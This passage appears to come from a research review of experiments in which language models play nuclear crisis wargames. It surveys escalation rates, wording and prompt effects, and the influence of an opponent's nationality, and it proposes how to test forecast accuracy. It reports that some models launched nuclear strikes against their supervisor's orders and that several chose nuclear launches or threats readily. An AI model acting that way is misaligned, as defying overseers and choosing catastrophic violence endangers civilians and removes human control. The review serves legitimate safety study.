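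The 95 per cent figure for tactical use may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action at 450 points or above, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, and he reports that on three occasions a model made such a threat before anybody had used a nuclear weapon. The figure is also a share of games, so a game counts even if only one action among dozens reached 450 points. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that no model chose actions at that level more than 11 per cent of the time.

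The post's main complaint is about accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 points or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Accidents never made an action milder. They happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions, at 950 and 725 points. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, in the scenario where striking first was supposed to ensure survival.

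This criticism is fair, and it applies to the forecasts as well as the outcomes. Gemini predicted conventional war, at 100 points, but GPT-5.2 chose an action at 725 and the simulation carried out one at 1,000. The forecast was therefore 625 points below the choice and 900 below the outcome. Nobody could have foreseen the 275-point difference, because it came from a random draw. But accidents don't explain why the models so readily chose nuclear threats and limited strikes.

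In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that the models learned this from human writing. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials keep most of their doubts private. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but don't test it. They also warn against treating games between models as evidence about human leaders.

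### How wording changes a model's choices

Two papers from 2025 report less escalation. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), five models faced crises in which they could negotiate, match the opponent or escalate. All three choices had the same average result, but escalating was the riskiest. In three crises described in English, the models escalated in one of 720 decisions.

The models had the exact odds, as they would from a perfect forecast, yet the wording still affected how much risk they took. In a maritime crisis, they matched the opponent 75 per cent of the time when the text described possible losses, and 45 per cent of the time when it described possible gains. In a border dispute, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. A trade dispute showed no such pattern. The effect disappeared when Payne removed the stories and left only the mathematics. In a French version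 of the border dispute, the models escalated 12 times in 245 decisions, compared with none in the English version.

The rare escalation in the 2025 experiment is compatible with the results of the 2026 tournament because the incentives were different. Escalating won territory in the tournament, whereas in the earlier experiment it added risk without improving the average result. The models in the earlier experiment also made only one decision, so they had no reputation to defend and faced no repeated pressure from an opponent.

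In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce a model's escalation with small changes to its instructions and settings. They used the game from Rivera and colleagues' experiment and ran it ten times under each condition with Mistral-7B, a small model.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Think about balancing aims against unwanted reactions by adversaries | 4.61 | 28% |
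| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Make the model's output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |

Escalation fell when Elbaum and Panter asked the model to think about adversaries' reactions, which is close to asking it to use foresight. But they also told it that some reactions were undesirable, so it may simply have followed that hint. They didn't measure whether its predictions improved. They chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain, so the effect on more capable models could be larger or smaller.

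Their result also raises a question about Payne's tournament, where models had to write a forecast every turn and then explain why their action made sense given that forecast. Every game included these steps, so he can't show whether writing a forecast made the models bolder, more careful or neither.

### Retests with newer models

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

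These rates are far lower than Payne's, but the two tests measure different things. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision from a list of five, with no live opponent to predict, while a model in Payne's tournament had up to 40 turns in which to escalate. If a player has a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independent of the other turns, it has a 55 per cent chance of using one at least once in a 40-turn game.

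Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers often changed when a question was repeated. When they asked each question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by at most 8 percentage points. The choice of country mattered more, with an average rate across the models of 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

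Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a nearly perfect forecast of victory. Each model advised a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that a launch would win at once and that retaliation was impossible, but didn't mention civilians. The table shows the share of runs with an English prompt in which each of four models launched.

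| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already sure to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This resembles the earlier case of an agent that has no reason to prefer a deal because it is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting. In the last column, the models were going to win anyway, but their choices still differed completely. Claude Sonnet sometimes launched to remove any remaining doubt. In this scenario, it launched 8 per cent of the time when it used moral language in its English reasoning and 65 per cent of the time when it didn't.

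Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the last column rose from 40 to 93 per cent when it was asked to write all of its analysis in English. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent's experiment shows that a model's response to a certain victory depends heavily on how it reasons. Because every version promised the same certain victory, the experiment can't show the effect of the certainty itself. Versions with a 60 or 80 per cent chance of success would provide the missing comparison.

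All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, rarely used nuclear weapons in the benchmark, and was restrained in Payne's tournament until it faced a deadline. Its behavior in any one test would have been a poor guide to its behavior in the other two.

The enemy's identity can also outweigh the forecast. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test, Fitoussi (2026) asked newer models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the people near the battery were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, so it isn't common to all Claude models.

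*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including some built to reason at length before answering. Better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour in the simulations, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. But reasoning ability is not the same as accurate prediction, and models differ in much more than how well they predict.

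In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own nuclear wargame with AI players and called for research into what causes the escalation. An experiment that changed only the quality of a model's forecasts would answer part of that question.

### How to isolate foresight

None of the experiments described above kept the model the same and randomly varied the accuracy of the forecasts it received. The closest is *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis in which people and two older GPT models received advice from an AI system in a situation like Stanislav Petrov's. It reports that both the people and the models relied too much on the advice, a tendency called automation bias. This helps show whether an agent will trust a forecast, but not how its behaviour changes as forecasts improve.

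A direct test would use one version of one model, with the same settings and instructions throughout, and researchers would supply the forecasts. To control how well agent A can foresee the moves of its opponent, B, they could let B choose first without telling A, then give A a report that names B's real choice 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. To control how well A can foresee the outcome of a fight, they could set A's true chance of winning in advance and decide each fight with a random draw at those odds.

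Fixed rules should decide what happens after each move. In many wargames, another language model acts as referee. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that this can itself cause escalation, because the model's text determines what happens in the simulation. A researcher using such a referee couldn't tell whether a better forecast had changed the player's behavior or the referee's.

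The examples in earlier sections provide predictions to test.

| What the researchers vary | Settings | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| How often a report on B's strength is right, when B is probably strong | 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100% | War is most common at 70% |
| Who sees a forecast of the winner, when both sides underestimate A | Neither side, A alone or both | War is most common if only A sees it |
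| What each side loses by fighting | 0.1 or 0.25 of the prize | Fewer wars at 0.25 |
| Whether there is a deadline | None, or a known last turn | The losing side escalates near the end |

Experiments need to test several levels of accuracy because the effect of accuracy on escalation can change direction. In the earlier example with a strong or weak B, neither the least accurate report nor the perfect one led to war, but a report in between did. A researcher who compared only the two extremes would wrongly conclude that accuracy made no difference.

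The number of games depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect. If a and b are the shares of games that end in war under two conditions, and m is their average, each condition needs about

[1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

games. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. For a change from 60 to 40 per cent, the answer is 97 games per condition. A change from 60 to 50 per cent would take 388, and one from 60 to 30 per cent only 42. Payne's whole tournament had 21 games, so it could reveal very large differences but would probably miss moderate ones.

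Researchers could run fewer games by pooling those with private forecasts and those with shared ones, but this could hide the forecasts' effects. Suppose a model fights in 50 per cent of games without a forecast, 60 per cent when only it has one and 40 per cent when both sides share one. The games with forecasts would average 50 per cent, so the pooled comparison would show no effect. Researchers would need about 97 games of each kind to detect the difference between private and shared forecasts.

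The researchers could write 20 or 30 crises, because results from a single story might depend on that story, even if it were repeated 97 times. They could play each crisis under every condition so that a provocative story couldn't make one condition look more dangerous than another. They should also include games in which the model receives a message as long as the forecast but with no useful information. Otherwise, they might mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of a better forecast, and Touchent's results suggest that a single added instruction can have a very large effect.

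Experiments should vary accuracy and confidence separately. In some games, the model could be told correctly that its report is right 70 per cent of the time, and in others, it could be told falsely that the same report is right 95 per cent of the time. If false confidence causes the extra fights, better calibration might prevent them even if accuracy stays the same.

The researchers could also ask the model for its own probabilities and score them with a common measure, the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an opponent escalates on 60 per cent of turns. A forecaster that always gives a probability of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another gives 80 per cent on some turns and 20 per cent on the rest, and the opponent escalates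 at those rates. It is also calibrated, but scores 0.16. Only the second forecaster could help a model decide when to hold back, because its probabilities distinguish the more dangerous turns from the less dangerous ones.

The same score can measure how well AI systems forecast real events, such as elections. But a model that forecasts elections well could still forecast badly in a crisis and make Claude's mistake at turn 11. An election result seldom depends on one forecaster's prediction, whereas an opponent may change its plans once it knows that somebody is predicting them.

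Finally, the researchers should record escalation, fights and damage separately, because a model with perfect forecasts might make more threats but start fewer wars. They should also repeat the test with each new model, because better forecasts could lead one model to escalate less and another, with different goals, to escalate more.
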